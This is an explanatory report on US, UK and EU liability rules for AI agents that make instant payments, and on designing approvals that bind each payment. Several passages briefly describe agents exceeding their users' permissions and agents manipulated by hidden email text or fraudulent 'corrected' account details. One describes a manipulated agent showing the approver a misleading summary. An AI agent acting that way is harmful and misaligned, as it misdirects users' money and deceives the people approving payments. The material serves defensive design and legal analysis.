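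She might also claim that the bank made an error. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm that warns banks about this risk, notes that Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. If "incorrect" covered an agent's misreading, banks would in effect insure customers against their own software's mistakes. The more natural reading is that a transfer is incorrect when the bank doesn't follow the order it received.

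A consumer who believes a fraudster's story and tells her agent to pay him has authorised the transfer, so Regulation E doesn't require her bank to refund it.

### Claims against the agent's provider

A customer who can't get a refund from the bank may try the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin thinks these claims carry the greater legal risk, because the payment statutes don't say what happens when an agent goes beyond its user's wishes. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight connection that meets every stated requirement but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, even though she never said so.

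Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims of this kind, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms of service. Companies can negotiate better terms, and participants in the Clifford Chance meeting expected contracts to determine most of how losses are divided between businesses.

A company that gives customers its own credentials for paying through an agent may owe them refunds directly, even if it isn't a bank. The CFPB explains that "financial institution" in Regulation E includes anyone who issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide transfer services, and such a company could meet that definition.

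### United Kingdom

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it suspects the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities. The customer may have to bear the first £35. She can lose the whole sum if she acted fraudulently or if she failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep her credentials safe. She has up to 13 months to report the payment, and the bank must prove that she authorised it. Larger businesses can agree to weaker protection.

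A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with their bank. Malcolm Dowden, an AI law specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, sees the core issue as deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority. He expects disputes to depend on how the rules on consent interact with those requiring the payer to follow the bank's terms and those on liability for unauthorised payments.

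The UK also makes banks reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. Since October 2024, this duty has covered consumers, charities and very small businesses that pay by Faster Payments or CHAPS within the UK. The paying bank refunds the customer up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank contributes half. The paying bank may deduct up to £100, though not from a vulnerable customer.

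The scheme excludes customers who were complicit in the fraud and, unless they were vulnerable, those who were grossly negligent. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. In the scheme's first nine months, banks refunded nearly 90% of the money lost in the cases it covered, largely from their own funds, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which designed the scheme.

An agent's plain mistake probably falls under neither set of rules. If the owner told her agent to pay a £94 invoice and it paid £940, she had consented to the agent making payments and no criminal deceived anyone. The bank has to help trace the money but doesn't have to refund it.

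The customer has a better case if the agent exceeded its permission, because she can argue that she consented only to payments within the limit she set. Her argument is strongest if the bank itself had recorded that limit. If she gave the agent her ordinary banking login, the bank can reply that the payment order arrived in the agreed form and that she broke the bank's terms by sharing the login.

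Both regimes could fail to cover a payment made by a manipulated agent. The reimbursement scheme requires a criminal to have deceived the consumer, and text hidden in an email can manipulate her agent without deceiving her. She would have to argue that the payment was unauthorised, and her bank could answer that she had authorised the agent. If the criminal deceives the consumer herself and the agent only carries out her instructions, she is in a much better position, because the scheme exists for such cases.

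The government has acknowledged that the regulations may not suit agents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*. The Treasury consulted from 14 July to 6 October 2026 (Buckingham Capital Consulting). It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agentic payments (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*).

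### European Union

The second Payment Services Directive has much the same refund rule as the British regulations, but caps the customer's share of the loss at €50 instead of £35. It gives customers no general right to a refund if a fraudster deceived them into paying.

EU law offers some protection against wrong account numbers. Banks in the euro area must compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer in euros, and warn her if the two don't match. If a bank fails to do this properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payment. But if the bank gives the warning and the agent ignores it, the customer probably bears the loss.

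A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules. The Council of the EU adopted its position in October 2026, and a European Parliament committee has since approved the text by 45 votes to two. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date of the full Parliament's vote. If the EU publishes the regulation in early 2027, the main refund rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

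The regulation adds a right to a full refund for consumers when a fraudster impersonates their bank. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the consumer must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and the bank can refuse the refund if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The Paypers notes that investment scams, romance scams and calls from fake police officers fall outside this right. An agent's plain mistake would also fall outside it, since nobody has impersonated the bank.

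Disputes about agents could depend on what counts as gross negligence. The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) describes it as "a significant degree of carelessness". Relevant circumstances include whether the customer took adequate steps to protect her credentials and whether she disregarded specific warnings from the bank. A bank might argue that giving a password to an experimental agent is grossly negligent. The argument would be weaker if the bank itself had offered a way to connect agents. The text also voids contract terms that increase the consumer's burden of proof, which limits how far a bank can protect itself by contract.

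| What went wrong | US business | US consumer | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a valid instruction | Business pays | Consumer probably pays | Customer pays | Customer pays, unless a faulty name check caused the loss |
| The agent exceeded its permission | Business pays, unless the bank ignored a written limit | Consumer probably pays, but this is disputed | Unclear; the customer's case is better if the bank knew the limit | Unclear, for the same reason |
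| An outsider manipulated the agent | Business usually pays | Unclear; the consumer has a good case for a refund | Unclear | Unclear |
| A fraudster deceived the payer | Business pays | Consumer pays | Banks refund eligible customers up to £85,000 | Customer usually pays; banks will refund some impersonation cases under the new regulation |

### When the bank's own agent makes the mistake

Suppose the building firm correctly orders a payment of $9,400, but a missing field holds it up. The bank's repair agent fills in the field but accidentally changes the amount and sends $94,000. The firm gave this agent no credentials and never asked for the larger sum. Under section 4A-303 of the UCC, the bank can charge the firm only $9,400 and has to recover the other $84,600 from the payee. If the agent sends the money to the wrong payee, the bank can't charge the firm at all.

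Consumers are at least as well protected. Under the official commentary on Regulation E (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*), a consumer isn't liable for erroneous or fraudulent transfers that a bank's employee starts. Software isn't an employee, but a bank would have trouble justifying why replacing the employee with software should leave its customer worse off. In the UK and the EU, the bank must restore the account because the customer hasn't consented to the mistaken payment.

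The bank's remedy against the payee is restitution, a legal claim to recover money that someone received by mistake and has no right to keep. Restitution doesn't reverse the payment, so the bank may have to sue. A payee who spent the money in good faith before learning of the mistake may have a defence. In some American states, a creditor who was owed the money and didn't know that the payment was a mistake may also have one. Revlon's lenders argued this after Citibank paid them in error in 2020.

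A bank can recover an overpayment much more easily if the money went to one of its own customers. If the bank's agent refunds the same $35 fee twice, the account agreement will often let the bank take back the second refund.

### Why a bank might insist on approval

A bank may ask for prior approval to prevent a loss that it would otherwise bear, or to get evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

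In disputes with American and British consumers, a record of approval could help the bank more than the customer. If a customer taps "approve" on a $2,000 transfer, she will find it hard to claim later that her agent acted without permission. That protects the bank even if she taps without reading, so the bank has a reason to ask for approval but less reason to make sure she checks the transfer carefully. She may lose a refund because of an approval that involved very little checking.

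A bank has more reason to offer American businesses human approval of transfers than to require it. Under section 4A-202, if a firm refuses a commercially reasonable security procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by orders made under one it prefers, the law treats the firm's choice as reasonable. If a bank offered a procedure in which a named employee approves every order, a firm that declined it on those terms so that its agent could work at night would carry the risk.

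In Britain, a customer's approval of a fraudulent payment doesn't end the bank's duty to reimburse her. If a criminal deceives her into sending £10,000, the paying bank and the receiving bank each bear up to £5,000. She would probably approve the payment if asked, so a fraud check or a phone call from someone who recognises the scam helps the paying bank more than asking for her approval. Banks in the EU will have a similar reason to look for impersonation once the new regulation applies.

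Goodwin notes that banks may restrict or forbid the use of their payment credentials with agents, which is an option for a bank that finds all this too uncertain.

When a bank's own agent makes a wrong payment, the bank can't shift the loss to the customer, so having an employee approve payments is worthwhile only if the employee catches errors. Approval is most justified when the agent sends a large sum to someone at another bank, and least justified when it refunds $35 to an account that the bank can correct the next morning.

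## Where in the timeline can a person approve, and what does the approval cover?

A person can approve an instant payment at any point before the bank submits it, and the rail's time limit doesn't start until about then. If the building firm's owner takes three hours to approve an invoice, those hours don't count toward the FedNow or SEPA Instant limit. The supplier still gets the money seconds after the bank sends it.

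A person's approval helps only if the bank sends the payment she approved. An agent could change the account number between approval and submission, or use one approval for two payments. The bank therefore needs a way to match each payment with its own approval.

### When the rail's clock starts

Under the Federal Reserve's operating procedures, a FedNow payment must settle or fail within 20 seconds of its time stamp. The agent's work on the invoice and the owner's decision both come before that stamp, so they don't count towards the limit.

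The bank's system should therefore get the approval before it builds and stamps the message. If it builds the message first, the 20 seconds will probably run out while the person approving it is still reading. FedNow will then reject the message, and the bank will need a new one with a new identification number. No money is lost, but the approval step will hardly ever work.

A payment can wait before the paying bank receives an order, between receipt and submission, or at the receiving bank. The legal rules for these three waits are very different.

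| Where the payment waits | Euro area | UK | US, over FedNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paying bank has received an order | No legal limit | No legal limit | No legal limit |
| Between receipt and submission | Almost no time, because the bank must forward the payment immediately | Normally until the end of the next business day, or the fourth business day if the bank reasonably suspects fraud | No fixed limit in FedNow's rules, but an order the bank hasn't accepted lapses after five business days |
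| At the receiving bank | Whatever remains of the ten seconds | The bank must credit the payee immediately, unless the law on criminal property prevents it | Whatever remains of the 20 seconds, or until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day if the bank has reasonable cause to doubt the payee's right to the money |

### Drafts and scheduled payments

Whether the bank has received an order depends partly on what the customer has allowed her agent to do. If the agent can only prepare payments, the bank holds a draft until the customer confirms it, even if she waits a week. If the agent has credentials to order payments, the bank receives an order as soon as the agent sends one. Asking the customer to approve it at that stage takes time the bank may not have.

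A scheduled payment looks similar to a draft, but if nobody does anything, it goes out, while a draft stays unpaid.

In the UK and the EU, a customer can usually cancel a scheduled payment until the end of the business day before it is due, which may also be sooner than the customer expects. Suppose an agent schedules a payment at 7 p.m. on Friday for 9 a.m. on Monday. The deadline may have passed before the agent placed the order, unless the bank treats the weekend as business days or allows later cancellation. A firm that wants its bookkeeper to decide on Monday should keep the payment as a draft.

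FedNow offers another way to wait, called a request for payment. The supplier's bank sends a request for the money, and the firm's bank shows it to the firm. The firm can accept or refuse the request until it expires, and no money moves in the meantime. The amount and the payee come from the supplier's bank, so the firm's agent can't introduce an error by misreading an invoice. A dishonest supplier can still request money it isn't owed, and a firm that switches on automatic acceptance gives up the chance to refuse.

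### The European Union's ten seconds

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, the ten seconds generally start when the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour on any day. The bank must then immediately check that the money is available, reserve or debit it, and forward the payment to the payee's bank, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Another law firm, CMS, explains in *Publication in the Official Journal of the European Union of the Regulation* that the payer's bank must restore the payer's account to its earlier state if it gets no confirmation in time.

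No bank employee can review a payment properly in that time. If the bank's software finds something suspicious, the bank can refuse the order, but the regulation gives it no general power to hold the payment overnight. The regulation also removes one common reason for a pause. Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024) notes that banks must screen their customers for sanctions at least once a day, instead of checking each instant payment against the EU's own lists.

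For a few kinds of order, the ten seconds start later. If the customer and the bank agree on a time for the payment, the order counts as received at that time. So if an agent places an order on Friday for nine on Monday, the ten seconds start at nine on Monday.

Companies often put many payments into one bulk file. Banks that accept such files for ordinary transfers must also accept them for instant ones, according to Mondaq. If the bank splits the file into separate payments, the ten-second limit for each payment starts when the bank has extracted it. The bank must begin splitting the file immediately and finish as soon as possible. A file of 300 payments may take longer than ten seconds, but the bank can't use the extra time to wait for an approver, so someone has to approve the file before the company submits it.

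The person approving a bulk file may also get no warning when a payee's name doesn't match the account number. Banks normally check this before a customer authorises a transfer, but companies can opt out of the check for bulk files. A company that lets an agent assemble its files probably shouldn't opt out.

Some company accounts require two people to approve a payment. If the form of consent agreed with the bank requires both signatures, the company has not consented until the second person signs, and the natural reading is that the bank doesn't have a complete order before then. One manager could sign on Friday evening and another on Monday morning without breaking the ten-second rule. By the same reasoning, an agent could prepare the payment and give the first approval if the agreement requires a person to give the second.

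The ten-second rule also limits what a bank's own repair agent can do. If an instant payment fails because of a missing field, the bank must restore the customer's account, so there is no pending payment to repair. The bank would have to ask the customer for a corrected order.

### When a UK bank can hold a payment

British banks have more time, because the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require only that the money reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day after the payer's bank receives the order. A bank can use part of that time to review a payment, although customers expect most payments to go through at once.

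An amendment that took effect on 30 October 2024 lets the paying bank delay a payment for longer, until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. By the end of the next business day after receipt, the bank must have established reasonable grounds to suspect that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need more time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, before deciding whether to make the payment, and it can delay the payment only for as long as it needs.

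If the bank receives an order at noon on Monday, the ordinary deadline for the payment is the end of Tuesday. If the bank has grounds for suspicion by then, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday. It must normally tell the customer about the delay by the end of Tuesday, explain the reason and say what it needs from her. It is liable for any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay.

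Mere doubt about an agent would not meet this test. A bank may know that agents sometimes misread invoices, or that this customer started using one yesterday, but neither fact suggests that anyone has been dishonest. The rule doesn't cover mistakes, such as an agent ordering a payment of £940 instead of £94.

The rule fits a manipulated agent better. Suppose an agent suddenly pays a supplier's invoice to a new account that other customers have already reported for fraud. The bank then has evidence of dishonesty by a third party. The amendment's test is whether the order followed fraud, not whether the criminal deceived the payer herself, so the bank could probably hold the payment even if the criminal misled only the agent.

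A bank that is merely wary of agents has an easier option. It can agree with the customer that an agent's payment isn't authorised until she confirms it in the bank's app. Until then the bank has no valid order, so it doesn't need to suspect anyone to justify waiting.

### Waiting at an American bank

Section 210.45(c) of Regulation J bars future-dated FedNow orders unless the Federal Reserve Bank agrees in writing. A payment that needs approval on Monday therefore has to wait at the firm's bank or with the firm itself.

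Neither FedNow's rules nor Article 4A of the UCC sets a fixed number of hours for this wait. Under Article 4A, a bank generally doesn't have to accept a customer's order unless it has agreed to. An unaccepted order lapses at the close of the fifth business day after the day the bank should have carried it out. The bank may owe interest if the account held enough money and the bank never told the customer it was rejecting the order. So an American bank can queue an agent's orders for a person to approve, but it should explain the queue in its account agreement and tell the customer if an order is going to lapse.

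This also leaves time for a bank employee to check a repair. If the bank's agent proposes filling in a missing field on the firm's $9,400 payment, the employee can compare the proposal with the firm's original order before the bank sends anything to FedNow.

### What a hold at the receiving bank can do

On FedNow, a receiving bank with reasonable cause to doubt the payee's right to the money can hold a payment by accepting it without posting it. According to the official commentary in the eCFR, that cause can be suspected fraud, not only a match on a sanctions list.

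The deadline is midnight Eastern Time on the next business day. The receiving bank therefore has just over 24 hours if it replies to FedNow at 11:59 p.m. on an ordinary Wednesday, and 77 hours if it replies at 7 p.m. on a Friday. If the law might prevent it from either accepting or rejecting the payment, it must tell the paying bank by that deadline that the payment is still pending. The receiving bank may eventually have to block the money, for example by keeping it in a separate account.

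This hold is a poor substitute for the payer's approval, because the payer doesn't control it. The receiving bank decides whether to investigate, and the Federal Reserve's message charts list this response as optional. That bank may notice that the payee's new account has received money from six strangers, but not that the firm already paid the invoice on Tuesday.

The firm's money has also left by the time the hold starts. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' circular, the paying bank still owes its Reserve Bank the amount even if the receiving bank never accepts the payment.

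A hold gives the firm a better chance of recovering from a mistake it notices in time. The circular requires the receiving bank to respond promptly to a return request during the investigation, while the payee still cannot access the money.

Software can easily misinterpret this status. If the paying bank asks FedNow about the payment, FedNow will keep replying that the receiving bank accepted it without posting, even after that bank has made a decision. The paying bank has to ask the receiving bank for the current status. If an agent takes "without posting" to mean the payment failed and pays the supplier another way, the supplier could be paid twice.

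### What the approval should include

An approval as vague as "yes, pay the supplier" leaves the agent free to choose the amount, the account and the time. To protect the payer, an approval has to identify one payment precisely enough that the bank can refuse any other.

European and British law already requires part of this. Strong customer authentication combines two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. When a customer uses it to approve a remote payment, the bank must show her the amount and the payee. The resulting code works only once and only for that amount and payee. Exemptions include some for small payments and trusted payees.

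The rule is weaker for batches. The code must match the total amount and the list of payees, but it need not match the amount each payee receives. If an agent prepares a batch that pays one contractor £1,000 and another £3,000 and then swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same. A bank that wants to prevent this has to link the approval to each payment in the file.

Two recent proposals go further than the law. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets out a method for deciding what an organisation needs before it deploys an agent. Its example is an assistant at a fictional bank that explains bills and prepares payments. The client must approve each payment, and the approval covers only a particular account, payee, amount, currency and payment date, under stated conditions of validity. If any of these details changes, the client must approve again.

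The second proposal, *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026), adds the rail and the purpose of the payment to the details that the permission must cover. An independent inventor submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards and lets individuals submit drafts. It is not a standard.

| Detail in the approval | What could happen without it |
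|---|---|
| Paying account | The agent pays a supplier from the account reserved for wages. |
| Payee and account number | A fraudster's account number replaces the supplier's after approval. |
| Amount and currency | $9,400 becomes $94,000, or €9,400. |
| Rail | A payment that the owner expected to go by ACH goes out over FedNow and becomes final at once. |
| Expiry | An old approval releases a payment after the owner has started to dispute the invoice. |
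| Number of uses | The agent pays the same invoice twice. |

An agent can easily pay twice when it changes rails, so it makes sense to require a new approval even for a switch from FedNow to ACH, which gives the payer more chance to reverse a mistake. If a FedNow payment times out and the agent tries ACH instead, FedNow's duplicate check won't catch the ACH payment. A firm that wants some flexibility could approve "FedNow, or ACH if FedNow has definitely rejected the payment".

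### How the bank checks the match

In Das's design, the bank's software writes the payment's details in a fixed format and calculates a hash from them, a short code that changes if any of the details change. The format is fixed because "150" and "150.00" are the same amount but produce different hashes. The software then issues a permission tied to that hash. Just before the payment goes out, the system that releases it recalculates the hash from the live order and stops the payment if the two hashes don't match.

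The location of this check matters as much as its content. If the firm's bank shows an approval button on its website but also lets software send payments through a separate connection that doesn't ask for approval, an agent on that connection can send money without asking the owner. Das therefore puts the check in the component that releases the money. Cuneo and colleagues have a similar rule for their fictional bank, where the agent holds no credential that would let it bypass the approval.

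They also have the client review the payment in the bank's own interface. This is safer than asking for a "yes" in a chat with the agent. If the agent has misread the account number, its summary will probably repeat the error. If someone has manipulated the agent, its summary may show the supplier's correct number while the order contains another one. The bank's screen should show the details from the order the bank is about to send.

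None of this shows that the firm owes the money. If the fraudster's account number was already on the screen when the owner approved the payment, a payment that matches her approval exactly will still go to the fraudster.

No published evidence yet shows how well either proposal works in practice. Cuneo and colleagues say theirs has not been empirically validated. Das estimates that the checks would add one to ten milliseconds to a routine payment, but describes such figures as targets. He also has a patent application on related ideas, so he has an interest in their adoption. Still, banks already use hashes, expiry times and records of past requests, and the proposals mainly combine these at the point where money leaves.

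### Expiry and single use

An approval should expire because circumstances change. The supplier might send a credit note, or the bank might add the payee to its list of suspected fraudsters. In Das's worked example, a bank grants permission for ten seconds to pay €150 to one vendor over SEPA Instant. The short limit prevents an order from sitting in a queue overnight and going out after the bank has updated its list.

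Ten seconds would be too short for a person to decide, so she can approve the payment first, and the bank's software can issue the ten-second permission when it is ready to send. Her approval could last until the end of the evening, for instance. If it lasts too long, it may release a payment she no longer wants. If it expires too soon, she will have to approve the same invoice again after a routine delay, which wastes her time and may get her into the habit of approving payments without reading them.

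Failing to answer must never count as approval. If the owner doesn't respond before the request expires, the payment should remain unsent.

Limiting an approval to a single use is hard because computers can fail halfway through a payment. If the bank sends the payment before marking the approval as used, a crash between the two steps leaves the approval marked as unused, and the system may pay again when it restarts. If the bank marks the approval as used first, a crash could leave the supplier unpaid while the records suggest that the payment was made.

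Das's answer is to record the approval as used and the payment as pending, send the payment, and then record the result. If the system finds a pending payment after a crash, it checks what happened to that payment before doing anything else. Cuneo and colleagues apply the same principle to timeouts. If a payment may already have gone through, the bank compares its records with the actual outcome instead of sending another payment.

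The single-use limit should apply to completed payments, not attempts. If FedNow definitely rejects a message, no money has moved, so the bank could reasonably be allowed to try again under the same approval if the approval hasn't expired. If FedNow hasn't replied, the bank doesn't know whether the money has moved, so it must not use the approval for a new payment.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published with more than 60 partners in September 2025, is an open specification for purchases by agents. It records the shopper's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. The signature lets others check that the shopper's key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

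The first version of AP2 lets the shopper give permission in two main ways. If she is present, the merchant signs a cart with the goods, the price and an expiry time, and she then signs it on her own device. This signed cart, which AP2 calls a cart mandate, is her prior approval of a single purchase. If she expects to be away, she can sign an intent mandate, which describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as two concert tickets for at most $200. The agent can then complete the purchase without asking her again.

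A third document, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the card issuer that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present. This helps a bank that couldn't otherwise tell an agent's order from the customer's own. It could also help settle the disputes about authority that lawyers expect, since the bank and the customer would both have a record of what the customer signed.

However, AP2 doesn't yet fully cover instant payments. Google designed the first version around cards and left bank transfers for later. A shopper who signs a cart agrees to a merchant and a price, but an instant payment also needs an account number and a rail. If the signed documents don't include these, a bank would have to get approval for them separately. A signature also doesn't prevent someone from presenting the same document twice, so the bank still needs its own record of which approvals it has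 used.

### An approved payment that times out

Suppose the building firm lets its agent prepare payments but not order them. At seven on Friday evening, the agent reads the supplier's invoice and creates a draft for $9,400. The bank sends the owner a notification, which she opens at 8:40. She checks the account number against the one from last month's payment and approves the draft. Her approval covers one FedNow payment of $9,400 from the firm's main account to that account number, and it expires at ten o'clock.

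At 8:41, the bank confirms that the order matches her approval. It records the payment as pending, stamps the message and submits it. Twenty seconds pass without a response. Once the required 25 seconds are up, the bank asks FedNow for the payment's status. What it should do next depends on the answer:

- **The payment has settled.** The bank records it as complete, and nobody can use the approval again.
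- **FedNow rejected the payment.** The bank can try again before ten o'clock if the details are the same, using a new identification number for the message.
- **FedNow has no record of the message.** The bank can resend it with the original identification number.
- **FedNow doesn't answer.** The bank checks its connection and contacts FedNow's support centre, which is open at all hours. The payment stays pending.

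If the bank still has no answer, it should leave the payment pending even after the approval expires at ten. The expiry stops the bank from sending a new payment, but it doesn't show whether the first one went through. Someone also has to follow up fairly soon, because a bank can send FedNow a status request only on the same FedNow business day or the next one, and Saturdays and Sundays count as business days. By Monday morning, staff would have to use FedNow's query tool, which goes back seven days.

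Meanwhile, the agent may notice that the supplier hasn't confirmed the payment and prepare an ACH transfer for the same invoice. The bank refuses to send it under the first approval, because the rail is different and the FedNow payment is still pending. The owner gets a new approval request, which should show her both payments side by side. If she sees that the first may have gone through, she can decline the second.

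At 8:50, an email that appears to come from the supplier gives "corrected" bank details. The agent changes the account number and prepares another draft. Her earlier approval doesn't cover the new number, so the bank asks her again. The changed number gives her a reason to phone the supplier before she answers.

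## Do laws or supervisors require a person to approve?

No general rule in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a person to approve every instant payment that an AI agent starts. British and EU law comes closest, because banks must usually check the payer's identity each time the payer orders a payment online. But the law allows exceptions, and some would let an agent pay a supplier every week without a person confirming each payment.

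Some officials want a person to approve important payments, but they have mostly said so in speeches and guidance, which don't bind banks the way a law does. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) explains that officials also want institutions to stay accountable for their own AI agents and to be able to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

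### Strong customer authentication

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must apply strong customer authentication when a customer logs in to her account online, orders an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. She must prove her identity with two of three kinds of evidence: something only she knows, something only she has, or something she is, such as a fingerprint.

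For online payments, a rule called dynamic linking ties the authentication to one amount and payee. If a business owner in Dublin confirms a payment of €9,400 and her agent then changes the amount to €94,000, the bank has to ask her to confirm again.

These duties are binding and apply to payments that customers order, including through their own AI agents. They don't apply when a bank's own agent refunds a fee or repairs a stuck payment. A bank that wants an employee to check that work has to make its own rule.

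Even when a customer's agent orders a payment, the law requires only proof of identity, which the customer can give without thinking about the payment. If she gives the agent her password and lets it read the codes sent to her phone, the agent may be able to pass both checks while she is asleep. This would probably break her bank's terms, but the bank would see a valid authentication. A fingerprint is much harder to delegate, so a bank that wants a person to take part can require one for orders from agents.

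A customer could also use a payment initiation service, a licensed company that orders payments from her bank at her request. Participants in the Clifford Chance meeting said regulators might adapt this existing legal category for agents. The bank would then deal with a regulated company instead of unknown software, though it would still have to authenticate the customer unless an exemption applied. Participants also said the law has no recognised framework specifically for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

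### When an agent could pay without a new check

EU law lets banks skip strong authentication for several kinds of payment. The UK has similar exemptions, with limits in pounds.

| Exemption | When it applies | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | The customer has put the payee on a list at her bank and authenticated herself when she did so | Pay a listed supplier any sum that the bank's own limits allow |
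| Recurring payments | The customer authenticated a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee | Keep paying a fixed rent, but not an electricity bill that varies |
| Low values | The payment is at most €30, and the customer has made no more than €100 of such payments, or no more than five in a row, since she last authenticated herself | Make a few small purchases before the bank asks for her again |
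| Secure corporate processes | A company uses a dedicated payment connection that isn't open to consumers, and the supervisor is satisfied that it is equally secure | Pay suppliers at any hour, including new ones |
| Low fraud risk | The bank's analysis finds little risk and its overall fraud rate is low enough; the ceiling is €500 at most | Make a typical household purchase |

The law sets no maximum amount for payments under the trusted-payee exemption, but the exemption is safer than that suggests. If a fraudster puts a new account number on the Dublin firm's invoice, the bank has to ask the owner to approve the payment because the account isn't on the trusted list. The agent could still pay a listed supplier twice or add a zero to the amount, but an honest supplier will usually return the money.

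The corporate exemption carries more risk. A supervisor can be satisfied that the connection is secure against intruders without knowing whether the company's agent reads invoices correctly. If the agent sends 300 payments to new payees overnight through that connection, the authentication rules don't require anyone at the company to review them. Whether anyone does depends on the company's own controls and its agreement with the bank.

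All these exemptions are optional, and banks have a reason to use them carefully. If a bank doesn't require strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer generally bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

### What European and British regulators have said about agents

The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts the EU's detailed authentication standards. In November 2025, it published an assessment of how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, fits with banking and payments law. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which it lists as including software that assesses whether a person can repay a loan, but not software that pays invoices. The EBA will have to write new authentication standards under the coming Payment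 Services Regulation, and could use them to address agents directly.

The UK may change its rules sooner. Since 2024, the government and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have planned to replace the detailed authentication requirements with FCA rules that focus on outcomes. The Treasury's 2026 consultation could lead to further changes for agents. Participants in the Clifford Chance meeting expected FCA guidance and thought uncertainty was holding institutions back.

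FCA officials have not called for human approval of each payment. In July 2026, a review that Sheldon Mills led for the regulator described agents that manage customers' finances within agreed limits. Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). But in October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator wanted to make full use of its existing powers first, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

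Later that month, the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice from firms' tests of AI. The good practices include human oversight, controls that match the risk, and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. This guidance mainly concerns the systems firms run themselves. The FCA plans to work with industry on a "trusted framework" for customers' agents, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

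The firmest change the FCA has announced is an extension of its rules on reporting major incidents, which Legal 500 says will cover significant AI failures and near-misses. A bank might then have to report that its agent almost sent a large payment to the wrong account, but the change wouldn't require the bank to have a person approve the next one.

In November 2026, four leading UK regulators said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy and for complying with existing law (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). So a bank can't excuse a wrong payment by saying that software made it, but it can still decide which payments its staff need to review.

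### The Bank of England's position

In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

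In November, her colleague Sasha Mills set out a narrower role for people. HeadTopics' *MAS Launches AI Missions to Close Regulatory Gap in Financial Tech* summarises the safeguards she wants: narrow and revocable permissions, human approval of key decisions, logs that auditors can check, and a way to pause systems instantly. The two officials' views are broadly compatible, because people can approve key decisions without approving every action. Neither speech created a legal duty, and a bank would have to decide whether paying a £9,400 invoice is a key decision.

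Requiring a person to approve key decisions wouldn't disrupt much at present. Mills cited a survey in which 80% of firms used agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy and none used them for core financial actions. Legal 500 gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey, published by the Bank and the FCA in October. The 80% refers to the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and most of their agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The firms that took part may not be representative of British finance as a whole.

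### United States

Article 4A of the UCC, Regulation E and Regulation J do not require a person to approve each instant payment. A business and its bank can agree on a security procedure that software completes by itself.

The federal banking agencies' 2021 guidance on authentication advises banks to use multi-factor authentication or equally strong controls for high-risk transactions. It also covers connections between computer systems, where no person is present. The guidance is advisory and concerns establishing who or what is sending an order.

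The agencies also publish guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a model. The version that replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, although expectations for a bank's own agents would fit naturally there. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, so an examiner could criticise a bank whose agent sends money without adequate controls, but couldn't cite the model risk guidance as calling for a human approver.

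*Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argues that American regulators increasingly expect firms to deal with the risk of unauthorised actions by their AI agents. It suggests controls like those for employees, including approval gates, and tests of whether an agent still waits for approval when someone tries to manipulate it. This is legal advice about firms' own agents, and it doesn't describe an existing obligation to approve every payment.

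There is even less official guidance on customers' agents. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account. She declined to take a position but promised to coordinate with the bank regulators within the existing legal framework, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

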